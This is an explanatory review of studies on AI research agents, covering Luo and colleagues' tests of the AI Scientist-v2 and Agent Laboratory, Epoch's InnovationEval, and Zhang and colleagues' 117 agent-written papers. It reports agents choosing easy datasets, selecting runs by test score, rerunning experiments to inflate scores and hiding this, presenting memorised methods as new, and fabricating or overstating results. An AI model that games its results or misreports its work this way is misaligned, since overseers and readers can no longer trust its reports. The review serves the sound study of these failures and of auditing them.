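*The More You Automate, the Less You See*, published in September 2025 by Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, describes controlled tests of these choices in two open-source systems. One was the AI Scientist-v2, whose workshop paper confused embeddings with hidden states. The other was Agent Laboratory, which the chip company AMD developed with Johns Hopkins University. It is meant to help scientists carry out their own ideas, and users can step in at any stage or leave it to work alone.

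The team looked for four faults: picking favourable datasets, letting test data into training (data leakage), reporting only flattering measures (metric misuse), and reporting whichever run did best on the test data (post-hoc selection).

### A task with no history

These faults are hard to identify in ordinary research. A system may pick a famous dataset because it is an easy test or because using it is customary. If the system then scores well, its language model may have seen the test answers during training.

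Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task called symbolic pattern reasoning. Each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts the row if it meets all of several conditions and rejects it otherwise. For example, a rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The AI system has to design a program and train it on labelled rows to predict the labels of new ones.

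The team made up the rules and generated the data, so no model could have memorized the answers, and no dataset was more popular than another. They could also set each dataset's difficulty and change one thing at a time.

### Which datasets to test on

For the first experiment, the researchers built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty. Each harder dataset had a more complex rule, more kinds of symbol or longer rows. The researchers gave the datasets random five-letter names, shuffled the list for every run and asked the system to choose four. The only clue to difficulty was a "state-of-the-art" score beside each name, presented as the best earlier result. The researchers had made these scores up, giving easier datasets higher ones. They ran each system 1,000 times with the scores and 1,000 times without them, stopping each run once the system had chosen.

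Without the scores, the AI Scientist-v2 chose datasets fairly evenly across five levels of difficulty, with 18.0% of its selections at the easiest level and 23.3% at the hardest. With the scores, 47.1% were at the easiest level, and the share from the two hardest levels combined fell from 41.5% to 24.9%. The instructions asked every research plan to name its datasets, but only a minority did. These figures come from those plans, 308 without the scores and 350 with them.

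The instructions also set the goal of a method that generalizes across rule complexity, row length and number of symbols. Even accurate results on four easy datasets cannot show that a method does this. A reader who saw only those results could not tell that harder datasets were available.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the system naturally prefers easy tests. The prompt required the system to justify its choice partly by how the datasets "align with your algorithm's strengths", which invites favourable selection. The earlier scores clearly influenced the choice, but the system might have used them differently under a neutral prompt. It also chose the datasets before running anything, so it could not have picked them because its own method had done well on them. And a high earlier score is harder to beat, so a preference for datasets with high earlier scores would produce impressive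 scores more readily than large improvements.

Agent Laboratory, by contrast, usually took the first four datasets on the list, with or without earlier scores. It made an explicit choice in 945 of the 1,000 runs with earlier scores, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four. Without the scores, the figure was 79.6%. Choosing four of the 20 datasets at random would produce the first four about once in 4,845 runs.

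The team had shuffled the list, so this tendency did not favour easy datasets. In ordinary use, though, a person might well list the most familiar or convenient datasets first, and the system would probably test on those without checking whether they suited the question.

### Which result to report

Machine learning researchers usually split their data into three parts. They train a model on the training data, compare different versions of it on the validation data, and save the test data to estimate how well the version they chose will do on new examples. If they instead pick the version with the highest test score, that score will tend to be too high.

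Both systems produce many candidate experiments and use a language model to choose among them. Lu and colleagues describe the AI Scientist's search as having four stages. GPT-4o decides which experiments to develop further based on performance, the course of training and the quality of the plots, and at the end of each stage a language model picks one experiment to carry into the next. Agent Laboratory scores each run from 0 to 1 and builds on the one with the highest score. Luo and colleagues found that the selector in both systems had access to results on the test data.

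To find out whether the selectors used those results, the team took 20 research projects and picked five candidates from each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. Then they made a second version of each set in which they changed only the test scores, reversing them so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A selector that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates from both versions.

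Each selector judged each set ten times, which gave 200 choices per version. The table shows how often it picked each candidate.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, test scores reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
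| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist-v2 never picked the lowest-ranked candidate from the original sets, but picked it almost half the time when it had the best test score. Agent Laboratory changed its choices less and still most often picked the candidate that had done best in training and validation.

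The 200 choices come from only 20 projects, so they are not independent. But a few unusual projects could not have produced all 98 cases in which the AI Scientist-v2 picked the bottom candidate. Each project contributed ten choices, so those cases must have come from at least ten projects.

The reversed scores are artificial, however. A version that does well on validation data usually does well on test data too, so in practice a selector would often make the same choice with or without the test scores. The experiment shows what the selectors prefer, but not how much this preference inflates the scores in finished papers. Measuring that would require testing the reported models again on fresh data. The effect probably matters most when several candidates are nearly equal, because a chance difference can then determine which one the system reports.

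Rerunning the winning version would only partly correct the problem. The AI Scientist averages its results over several seeds, but if every run uses the same test data, a version that won because it happened to suit that data will keep its advantage.

The fault lies partly in the systems' design, so a more capable language model might not remove it. A more reliable solution would be to hide the test scores from the selector until it has made its final choice, which is also the usual rule for human researchers.

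### Leakage and metrics

To test for data leakage, the team gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. With 20% wrong, a program that had learned the rule perfectly would agree with only 80% of the labels. A score well above that would suggest that the test labels had been used in training. Each system did 20 runs.

Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes used only part of the supplied data or generated a new dataset. The AI Scientist-v2 did this in five runs where it reported scores above the limit, including three of 100%. A new dataset would not have contained the team's wrong labels. Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit once, scoring 71% against a limit of 70% after using a subset of the data. In another run it made its own dataset and logged faster training or prototyping as the reason. Its papers mentioned neither change, and the AI Scientist-v2's papers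 sometimes omitted similar ones. The scores were real, but readers of papers that omitted these changes would have thought the scores came from the original data.

To test for metric misuse, the team invented two equally reasonable ways to measure accuracy. Shape-weighted accuracy gives each row a weight equal to the number of different shapes in it, so a row with four shapes counts four times as much as a row with one. Colour-weighted accuracy does the same for colours. The team could make either score lower than the other by mislabelling some of the rows with four shapes or some of those with four colours. A system that chose metrics to make its results look better would report only the higher score.

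The order of the two measures in the prompt influenced reporting more than the results did. When shape-weighted accuracy came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not it was the more favourable one. It chose the measure while planning, before it had any results. When colour-weighted accuracy came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only shape-weighted accuracy, which was more favourable in those runs, but three cases are too few to establish a pattern. The AI Scientist-v2 usually reported both, though in 16 of its 40 runs it used neither and substituted measures such as training loss. Luo and colleagues described these choices as arbitrary and found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

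Some other accounts of the study are harsher than the paper. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk about the work, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that the systems peek at test data, perhaps counting selection by test score as peeking. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected. The paper describes datasets that the systems invented without disclosing it, but it does not show that they did so because results were disappointing.

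### What an auditor could find

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects from the two systems, half with the fault and half without. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the auditor, gave it the task description and a list of warning signs for that fault, and had it classify each project as having the fault or not. In one condition it received only the finished paper, and in the other it also received the code and logs. Guessing would be about 50% accurate.

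| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did little better than guessing, flagging 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones. With the logs and code, it flagged 78% of the faulty projects, but also 30% of the sound ones.

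That many false alarms would be a serious problem if faults were less common than in this balanced sample. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers had a particular fault. At these rates, the auditor would catch about 78 and also flag 270 papers without it, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong. A journal could use the auditor to decide which papers need a closer look, but not to reject papers.

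Some of the gap between the two conditions may come from how the team built the examples. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the team inserted them by hand. To create leakage, they edited the code so that the training set included the test set, then changed the logs to match. They don't mention changing the paper. If they left it unchanged, an auditor who saw only the paper had no evidence of the leak. That would make the result for leakage almost inevitable, though the setup is somewhat realistic, since a real leak may also leave no trace in a paper.

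The comparison for dataset choice and post-hoc selection is more informative, because both faults occurred in the systems' own work. An auditor can spot post-hoc selection by comparing the result in the paper with all the other runs in the logs. The 70% accuracy may be an underestimate, because the prompt in the study's appendix describes post-hoc selection but ends by asking whether the paper involves data leakage, though this may be only a copying error. The study did not test logs without code or code without logs, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

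A later system did much better on a somewhat different test. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that saves every action in an organized record, which separate audit agents can search. The researchers inserted errors into these records, and their auditor achieved an F1 score of 96.5%, compared with 75% for Gemini with logs and code in the earlier test. F1 combines the share of errors an auditor finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. The higher score could come from the newer auditor, the better records or easier errors.

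Queen and colleagues also tested human reviewers. Reports from people with an audit agent matched an inserted error nine times as often as reports from people with only the paper and code. They argue that access to records is not enough, because nobody can read millions of lines of logs and code before every decision. The auditors also found a genuine case in which their own agent had gained access to test data while developing a model. The team traced the problem to a particular round, restored an earlier version, blocked the access and repeated the affected work.

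Even a complete log may not be enough to judge whether a choice was reasonable. Yin and colleagues point out that an entirely accurate record can describe a biased benchmark. An auditor can see from the log that an agent chose four datasets out of twenty, but still needs to know which ones would have made a fair test. When the auditor in Luo and colleagues' experiment had the logs and code, it wrongly flagged 42% of the sound dataset choices, a higher false-alarm rate than for any other fault.

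Another approach is to limit the agent's choices in advance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, built a system whose "validation contracts" specify which comparisons each stage of a project requires and which files it must produce. In their audit, 3.6% to 16.7% of the system's claims had an unresolved mismatch with their sources, code or experiments, depending on the task and type of claim. All three rival systems did worse in every comparison. Such a contract would make it harder to drop an unfavourable dataset later, but whoever writes it could still choose easy datasets at the start.

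### Recommendations and replies

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require and audit the complete logs and code for any research that an AI system conducts autonomously. They also want developers to test their systems for the four faults, record every step and release the records with each paper. They acknowledge that an audit cannot catch a fault that never appears in the logs, and they warn that AI systems might learn to manipulate AI reviewers, a risk they did not study.

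The percentages come from tests of two systems that used language models available in 2025 and worked on an artificial puzzle. The team had to replace the AI Scientist-v2's original coding model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with OpenAI's o3-mini because Anthropic had retired it. Current agents may choose datasets and measures more carefully, and research outside machine learning may bring different problems. The method should apply more widely than the percentages, since anyone can reverse the test scores in another system and see whether its choices change.

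Shah presented the findings in Vancouver on May 6, 2026, at the World Conference on Research Integrity. Science Integrity Digest's *Reporting from the 2026 World Conference on Research Integrity* (2026) describes the talk. Shah warned of biased benchmark selection, data leakage and automated p-hacking, which means trying many analyses until one gives a publishable result.

Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, said the core findings "are worth taking seriously", according to NDTV, which cited a report in *Science*. He added that such systems already carry warnings that humans need to oversee every stage. Jeff Clune, who co-developed the AI Scientist, said the developers do not advocate publishing its output as is. Sakana AI did not respond to Undark's request for comment for *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026).

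Neither of the quoted replies addresses the selectors' access to test scores. In their 2026 article on the AI Scientist, Lu and colleagues list "a lack of deep methodological rigour" among its common failures, but not selection by test score. A person overseeing the system would catch such selection only by checking the discarded runs as well as the one in the paper.

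## Repeated runs reported as an improvement: Epoch AI's InnovationEval

The selectors in the tests by Luo and colleagues chose among different experiments. An agent can also raise its score by running the same experiment many times and reporting the highest result. This is called best-of-n selection, where n is the number of runs. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) found two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, doing this on InnovationEval. InnovationEval is a new test from Epoch AI, a research group that studies the progress of AI and where Owen works.

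In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, each agent had to invent a technique for post-training, the further training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text (Owen and Bye, 2026). Each agent had a starting codebase, a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 GPU-hours, but no internet access. A GPU-hour is one hour on one of the chips that train AI models. Epoch compared any gain with that of SDPO, a technique that human researchers published in January 2026 and that neither model had seen. The graders therefore knew that at least one good answer existed, and how good it was.

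### The method to match

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). After a model attempts a question, the training program shows it feedback, such as an error message or a correct answer from another attempt, and calculates how likely the model would now be to write each word of its original attempt. Training then moves the model towards these probabilities, so it learns which parts of its answer to change, without help from a stronger model.

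In one example, the model had to write a function that returned all the numbers from 1 to n. The feedback was "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the model assigned a lower probability to the part of its code that included n, although nobody had shown it a corrected version.

The usual alternative, GRPO, gives each attempt a single score and applies it equally to every word. If all the attempts at a question fail, the model learns nothing from that question. Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with an improved version of GRPO on questions in four sciences and on a test of software tool use. Average accuracy was 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with the improved GRPO.

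Each of their training runs took about six hours on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. If the agents' runs were about the same size, 3,000 GPU-hours would have been enough for 125 of them. An agent could use that many runs to try many ideas, or to repeat one idea until a run scored well by chance.

### What the agents did

Neither agent found anything close to SDPO. When they struggled to make progress, both launched training runs nearly identical to earlier ones. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents then submitted the best result for each dataset.

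According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both agents recognized that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores and did them anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and only for some of the measures. Sol's write-up omitted them.

A provenance check would not reject the scores, since each came from a real run of the named method on the named dataset. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite InnovationEval as a sign that misattributed numbers may be common, but it fits that category only loosely. The numbers were attributed to the right run, and the mistake was presenting the luckiest run as typical.

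### How much luck is worth

Suppose an agent's new method is exactly as good as the baseline, and its scores are normally distributed around the baseline's average with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. A single run is as likely to land below the average as above it, and the expected gain is zero. But the best of ten runs will almost always look like an improvement, because the chance that all ten land below the average is 1 in 1,024.

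The size of the apparent improvement follows from the expected value of the highest of n draws. For one run to be the best with a score of x, it has to land at x while the other n − 1 land below, and any of the n runs could be the one. Measured in standard deviations, the expected maximum is therefore

E(max) = n × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the curve that lies below x. For ten runs this comes to about 1.54. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 1.23, so a worthless method appears to gain about 1.2 points.

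The table shows the result for other numbers of runs. Its last two columns are averages over four datasets and differ only in how the agent picks its winners.

| Runs on each dataset | Expected best, in standard deviations | Apparent gain, best run for each dataset | Apparent gain, one run for all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 points | 0.23 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.93 points | 0.47 points |
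| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 points | 0.62 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.49 points | 0.75 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 points | 1.00 points |

Going from one run to ten adds 1.23 points, and the next ninety runs add less than 0.8, so an agent can get most of the gain from 100 runs without wasting much of its budget on reruns.

A gain of 1.2 points would be about a third of the 3.6 that Hübotter and colleagues reported for SDPO. So on tests where a respected new method gains three or four points, ten reruns of a useless one could produce an apparent partial success. The calculation assumes noise of 0.8 points, and the actual noise in InnovationEval may have been larger or smaller.

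The bias arises because the baseline doesn't get the extra runs. If the agent also ran the baseline ten times and reported the best score, the baseline would gain the same 1.2 points on average, and the apparent advantage would disappear.

### One winner or four

An agent that tests on several datasets can pick the run with the highest average and report that run's score on every dataset, or it can pick the best run for each dataset separately. Picking separately inflates the average more.

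Suppose an agent runs the same method three times. By chance, the first run scores a point too high on chemistry and 0.6 too low on physics, the second does well on physics and badly on biology, and the third does well on biology. If the agent has to report a single run, the lucky and unlucky scores partly cancel over several datasets. But an agent that picks a run separately for each dataset can take chemistry from the first, physics from the second and biology from the third, and so report only lucky scores.

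With four datasets and independent noise, picking the best run separately for each dataset inflates the average score twice as much as picking the run with the best average. If scores on a single dataset have standard deviation σ, the average of four has standard deviation σ/√4, or 0.4 points here. The best of ten such averages is then expected to be 1.54 × 0.4, or about 0.62 points too high. If the agent instead picks the best of ten scores on each dataset, each is expected to be 1.23 points too high, and so is their average.

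The factor shrinks if the noise is shared. When the errors on any two datasets have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average is σ × √((1 + 3ρ)/4). At a correlation of 0.5, picking one run for all four datasets yields 79% of the inflation from picking a run separately for each. At a correlation of 1 there is no difference, because a run's error is the same on every dataset. Shared noise is likely if one training run produces all four scores. If each dataset needs its own training run, the errors should be close to independent, and "one run for all" means one set of four training runs.

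The checkpoints that Fable 5 mentioned add another layer of selection. Hübotter and colleagues tested their models repeatedly during training and reported the highest accuracy that each reached within one hour and within five, so each figure is already the best of several. The comparison is still reasonably fair, because SDPO and GRPO had the same amount of time to reach a high score by chance. Rerunning only one method gives it a whole new series of checkpoints to choose from. This probably raises its best score more than testing the old run more often would, since neighbouring checkpoints of one run are nearly the same model and share most of the chance variation in their scores.

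### From 35% to 15%

Epoch expressed each agent's result as a share of SDPO's gain:

share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But the method made training much slower, so Epoch compared the scores again at similar wall-clock training times. It also counted only improvements within the scope of the task, which excluded gains from reruns. These changes reduced the figure to 15%. If SDPO's gain was the published 3.6 points, Sol's fell from about 1.3 points to about 0.5.

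Owen and Bye's summary gives one figure for the two corrections together, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from each. Training time alone could easily account for a drop that large. In the experiments by Hübotter and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored 65.9% on chemistry after one hour of GRPO and 74.5% after five hours, and its biology score rose from 35.1% to 59.9%. Both gains came from training longer with the same method, and both are larger than SDPO's average advantage. A slow method that gets the same number of training steps as a fast one trains for longer, which breaks the rule of a matched budget (equal compute, data and tuning for both sides).

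Which method scores higher can depend on the cutoff. In biology, SDPO was 15.5 points ahead of GRPO on Qwen3-8B after one hour but 3.1 points behind after five hours.

The rest of Sol's improvement involved little invention. Owen and Bye think it came from copying earlier methods that the model had access to. Fable 5 did worse, because its technique did not improve performance.

### What the write-ups credited

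Both agents described their new mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little. They barely acknowledged existing work, even where their own reasoning showed that they had built on it. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", but the agents left out that their methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

This kind of omission is hard to spot from the text, because a reader who sees a careful account of a mechanism beside a higher score will naturally assume that the mechanism raised the score. Sol's higher score had at least two other sources, the slower training and the reruns. Isolating the mechanism's effect requires switching it off, keeping everything else the same, and running both versions the same number of times.

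Human researchers who examine agents' work can be blunter about where a gain comes from. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes models competing to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule, from the baseline's 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75 in every run. The reduction is useful, and the post accurately describes it as a minor modification of an existing solution.

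### Models that already knew the method

While Epoch was finishing the study, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.1. The training data of both probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorized its details. Epoch could therefore use them to test whether a model that already knew the technique could get it to work, but not whether a model would invent it.

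Astra got the highest score of any model in the study, with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. When it presented the method, it did not mention SDPO or say that it had built on existing work, although it had searched the starting codebase for "SDPO" during the project. Owen and Bye conclude that the score was mostly due to memory.

This is a different failure from the reruns, and repeating the experiment would not expose it. Even if Astra's improvement held up on fresh runs, the claim to have devised the method would still be wrong. A reviewer who had never heard of SDPO could have read the code and still missed the error. The search in the transcript is much clearer evidence, because it shows that the model used the name before writing its version.

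Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments with negative results. It then presented a different change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to its score.

Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. None of the attempts, whether from memory or from the text, matched the original result. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out an idea is still a bottleneck, as is having one. The attempts may also have fallen short because the published result depends on settings that are hard to get right. Hübotter and colleagues mention two modifications that made training much more stable, one of which slows changes to the "teacher" version of the model.

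### Whether the agents were cheating

Owen and Bye call the reruns likely reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. They say it is unclear how much the behavior reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence.

An innocent mistake is harder to believe here than in most of the earlier cases. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who misread noise for weeks while training models in Greek, had not realized how much their scores varied, but the transcripts show that Sol and Fable 5 had. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also had trouble evaluating Sol. It tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete, and warned that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. According to the trade publication R&D World, METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any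 public model it had tested before, and OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its own documentation for GPT-5.6. METR's post is unlikely to exaggerate, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it before publication.

This evidence doesn't establish what the agents were trying to do when they wrote their reports. They may have treated the task as a contest for the highest number. In that case, fishing for checkpoints would be a sensible tactic, and the problem would arise only when the agent presented the number as evidence for its method. Fable 5's passing mention of the reruns fits this explanation better than a plan to hide them, while Sol's silence fits either. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's written reasoning need not reflect the process that produced its answer. The remark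 about fishing is therefore good evidence that Fable 5 had the relevant fact available, but weaker evidence of a motive.

### One innovation

InnovationEval compares every agent with a single human paper, and an unusual paper would distort the percentages. SDPO's gains were very uneven. After five hours of training with Olmo3-7B-Instruct, SDPO reached 80.0% on chemistry, compared with 56.7% for GRPO. On biology, SDPO scored about three points lower than GRPO with both of the models that Hübotter and colleagues trained. Chemistry supplies most of the average gain, so an agent's share of that gain could depend a good deal on which datasets the test includes.

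SDPO is also a published success, so an agent that falls short of it may still do as well as the typical researcher. Researchers try many ideas that don't work, and nobody knows how many human teams would have found something as good with 3,000 GPU-hours.

Other tests of research ability have used more tasks or more attempts. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models, with several attempts per model, in a contest to train a small language model faster. The longest runs lasted eight days on eight GPUs, or about 1,500 GPU-hours. Repeated attempts show how much one model's results vary, though a contest with a fixed target requires less originality than InnovationEval does.

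*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports a much better result for AI. On its eight research problems, the model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate, fixed agent writes the code. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, did better than the human experts. Sherburn estimates that it was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The human baseline for each task was the best attempt by any of at least two experts. This also selects a separate winner for each task, but here the selection favours the humans, which makes the model's lead more convincing.

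The two results are compatible. Sherburn gave the models a fixed problem and had another agent do the coding, whereas Epoch's agents had to find an idea, make it work and write it up. If execution is the bottleneck Owen and Bye describe, models should score higher when another agent handles the execution.

The finding about the write-ups depends less on SDPO, because reruns would inflate a score whatever the human method was, and the agents would still have known it. One task can't show how often agents report reruns as an improvement. Two agents did so when they were failing at a hard problem with a large budget, and they might do it less often when a legitimate method is working.

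### What the agents could have reported

Running a method many times is good practice, because the average of ten near-identical runs is a much better estimate of the method's quality than any single run. The reruns by Sol and Fable 5 would have been useful evidence if the agents had reported all of them, but they reported only the least informative part of the results.

The agent could still have reported its highest score if it had also stated how many runs there were, how much they varied, whether it picked a separate winner for each dataset, and how many runs the baseline had. Readers could then work out how much improvement luck alone would produce. For example, if an agent reports that its best of ten runs beat a single baseline run by 1.3 points, and that the runs had a standard deviation of 0.8, readers can calculate that about 1.2 points of that gain would be expected even if the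 method were no better than the baseline.

Hübotter and colleagues also selected among their results. They reported the highest accuracy each model reached, and chose the settings for SDPO and both versions of GRPO by accuracy after five hours. But they explained both choices in the caption of the results table and applied them to the baselines as well, which lets a reader judge the comparison even though it doesn't remove every bias.

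A cleaner solution is to use the reruns only for choosing a version, then discard their scores and measure the chosen version again. The new runs played no part in the choice, so selection can't have inflated their scores. In the image classifier contest, the LessWrong post's scores come from running each finished solution 200 times. Language model training takes too much compute for that, but InnovationEval's budget had room for a smaller check. Running the method and the baseline five more times each on four datasets would take 40 runs at 24 GPU-hours each, or 960 GPU-hours, about a third of the budget. With noise of 0.8 points per run, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.25 points, which is small enough to confirm a gain like SDPO's and to show that Fable 5's was much smaller.

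Sol would also have had to report the extra training time its method needed, and both agents would have had to name the earlier work they drew on. One report would then have described a slow variant of known techniques with a small benefit, and the other a technique with no measurable benefit. Epoch could have used either report without checking every result by hand.

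## One seed, one dataset, one model: 117 papers by coding agents

Sol and Fable 5 ran their methods many times and reported the best scores. Other agents instead run one small experiment and write it up as though it settled a general question. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, by Zhengxin Zhang and three colleagues at Cornell University, measures how common such thin evidence is in 117 papers by coding agents.

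The team built a simple framework called ResearchArena, which leads an agent through finding an idea, running experiments and writing a paper. They tested three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and Moonshot's Kimi Code with K2.5. Each agent wrote 39 papers, three in each of 13 fields of computer science. Five fields, such as compiler optimization, need only an ordinary processor (CPU). The other eight, such as computer vision, need a graphics processor (GPU), and the agents had one. The 117 papers cost about $1,000 in total.

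Every paper then went through three kinds of review. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that scores papers on the 0–10 scale of the ICLR conference, received only the manuscript. The three coding agents reviewed each paper with read-only access to its code, logs and result files. Finally, two members of the team assessed each paper together, with access to the files and all the AI reviews.

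### What counted as underpowered

The human reviewers labelled a paper underpowered if its experiments were too limited. Typical reasons were a single small dataset where the field would expect several, one model size where it would expect a range, and one seed for a comparison that depends on chance. The reviewers also used the label for papers presented as pilot or feasibility studies with limited evidence.

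| Agent | Underpowered, CPU fields | Underpowered, GPU fields | Underpowered, all fields | Experiments planned per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 13.3% | 33.3% | 25.6% | 10.6 |
| Codex | 40.0% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 5.7 |
| Kimi Code | 66.7% | 91.7% | 82.1% | 13.2 |

In statistics, an underpowered experiment is too small to distinguish the claimed effect from chance. Here the label also covers experiments with too few datasets or model sizes, so a paper with fifty seeds on one dataset could have very precise results and still be called underpowered. The team gives one combined figure for each agent, so it isn't clear whether seeds, datasets or model sizes were most often lacking.

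The totals are 10 papers for Claude Code, 16 for Codex and 32 for Kimi Code. The six-paper gap between Claude Code and Codex could easily be chance, but Kimi Code's rate is clearly higher. Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time per paper, about 4 hours compared with 7 for Codex and 13 for Claude Code.

Agents may have run single seeds partly because of their instructions. In its guidelines, ResearchArena told agents to use "a fixed random seed", the same one for the method and all baselines, and to simplify plans that looked too slow with "fewer seeds, smaller models, fewer datasets". Yet it asked reviewers whether results came from several seeds. Its advice on datasets was clearer, since it told agents to use several if they wanted to claim generalization.

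Weak hardware is another possible explanation, so Zhang and colleagues reran Codex in the eight GPU fields on eight H100s, which are much faster chips, with the same budget. The average score from the reviewers with file access fell slightly, from 4.50 to 4.26. It rose in three fields, stayed level in one and fell in four. Three papers per field are too few to show that better hardware makes papers worse, but the results give no sign that the original chip limited Codex. The team concludes that compute is not the bottleneck, which is a rather broad conclusion from a test of one agent, especially the one that planned the fewest experiments.

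All three agents also tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their own related-work sections mentioned newer ones. One Claude Code paper, on how data-cleaning steps affect each other, closely resembled an earlier method, ShapleyPipe, but didn't cite it or test against it. Beating an older method is a real result, but it doesn't support a claim to have improved on the best available method.

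### Honest pilots and inflated claims

Codex mostly wrote small empirical studies and often said in the title that they were small. One title describes the study as "A 12-Item Executable Pilot". Another paper, presented as a controlled study, tested a single image-recognition model on one dataset, CIFAR-10. The human reviewers found its scope too narrow to support broad conclusions.

The reviewers found papers that contradicted their own files in 5% of cases for Codex, 31% for Claude Code and 77% for Kimi Code. These papers reported numbers that differed from the results, described components that the code lacked, or gave training settings that differed from the configuration. The team calls all of these "fabricated results", although a wrong setting could be an oversight. In one of the much worse cases, the program for a Kimi Code paper on adapting image models generated its "results" by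 adding random variation to scores that the agent had typed into the code.

Zhang and colleagues think Codex's good record comes partly from its caution, since it ran narrower experiments. Readers learn little from a 12-item pilot, but a small study with an equally small claim is not overreach. The underpowered label covers small studies whether their claims are modest or sweeping.

One of Claude Code's papers, on the order in which a compiler applies its optimizations, claimed an evaluation on 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. A finding on 20 programs might have been worth reporting, but the false count made it look much more general than it was.

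### What the reviewers saw

To calibrate the manuscript-only reviewer, the team gave it 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected. The reviewer doesn't make a formal decision, so the team read each review and judged whether it recommended acceptance.

| Papers | Manuscript-only score | Recommended for acceptance | Score from reviewers with file access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
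| ICLR, accepted | 5.59 | 76% | not tested |
| ICLR, rejected | 5.34 | 52% | not tested |
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 41% | 4.60 |
| Codex | 4.93 | 13% | 4.51 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 5% | 3.38 |

The human papers have an average score of 5.42 when weighted by ICLR's acceptance rate of about 32%, so Claude Code's papers scored about as well as a typical human submission.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because this reviewer barely separates good submissions from weak ones. It scored accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, their spread implies that a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one only about 60% of the time. ICLR's human reviewers scored the two groups 1.52 points apart, but the comparison favors them because their scores helped decide which papers were accepted.

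The written recommendations were less favourable to the agents than the scores were. Claude Code's papers had a slightly higher average score than the rejected human papers, but the reviewer recommended fewer of them.

All three agents scored lower when reviewers could open the files: Claude Code by 0.85 points, Codex by 0.42 and Kimi Code by 0.86. Claude Code's lead over Codex nearly disappeared. The team judged that none of the 117 papers would have met the standard of a leading conference.

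The lower scores can't be attributed entirely to the reviewers' access to the files, because the reviewers had changed too. Across the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.89, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.69. Kimi Code, with full access to the files, gave higher scores than the Stanford reviewer had given without them. The experiment by Luo and colleagues is better evidence of the effect of access, since the same model judged the same projects with and without the code and logs.

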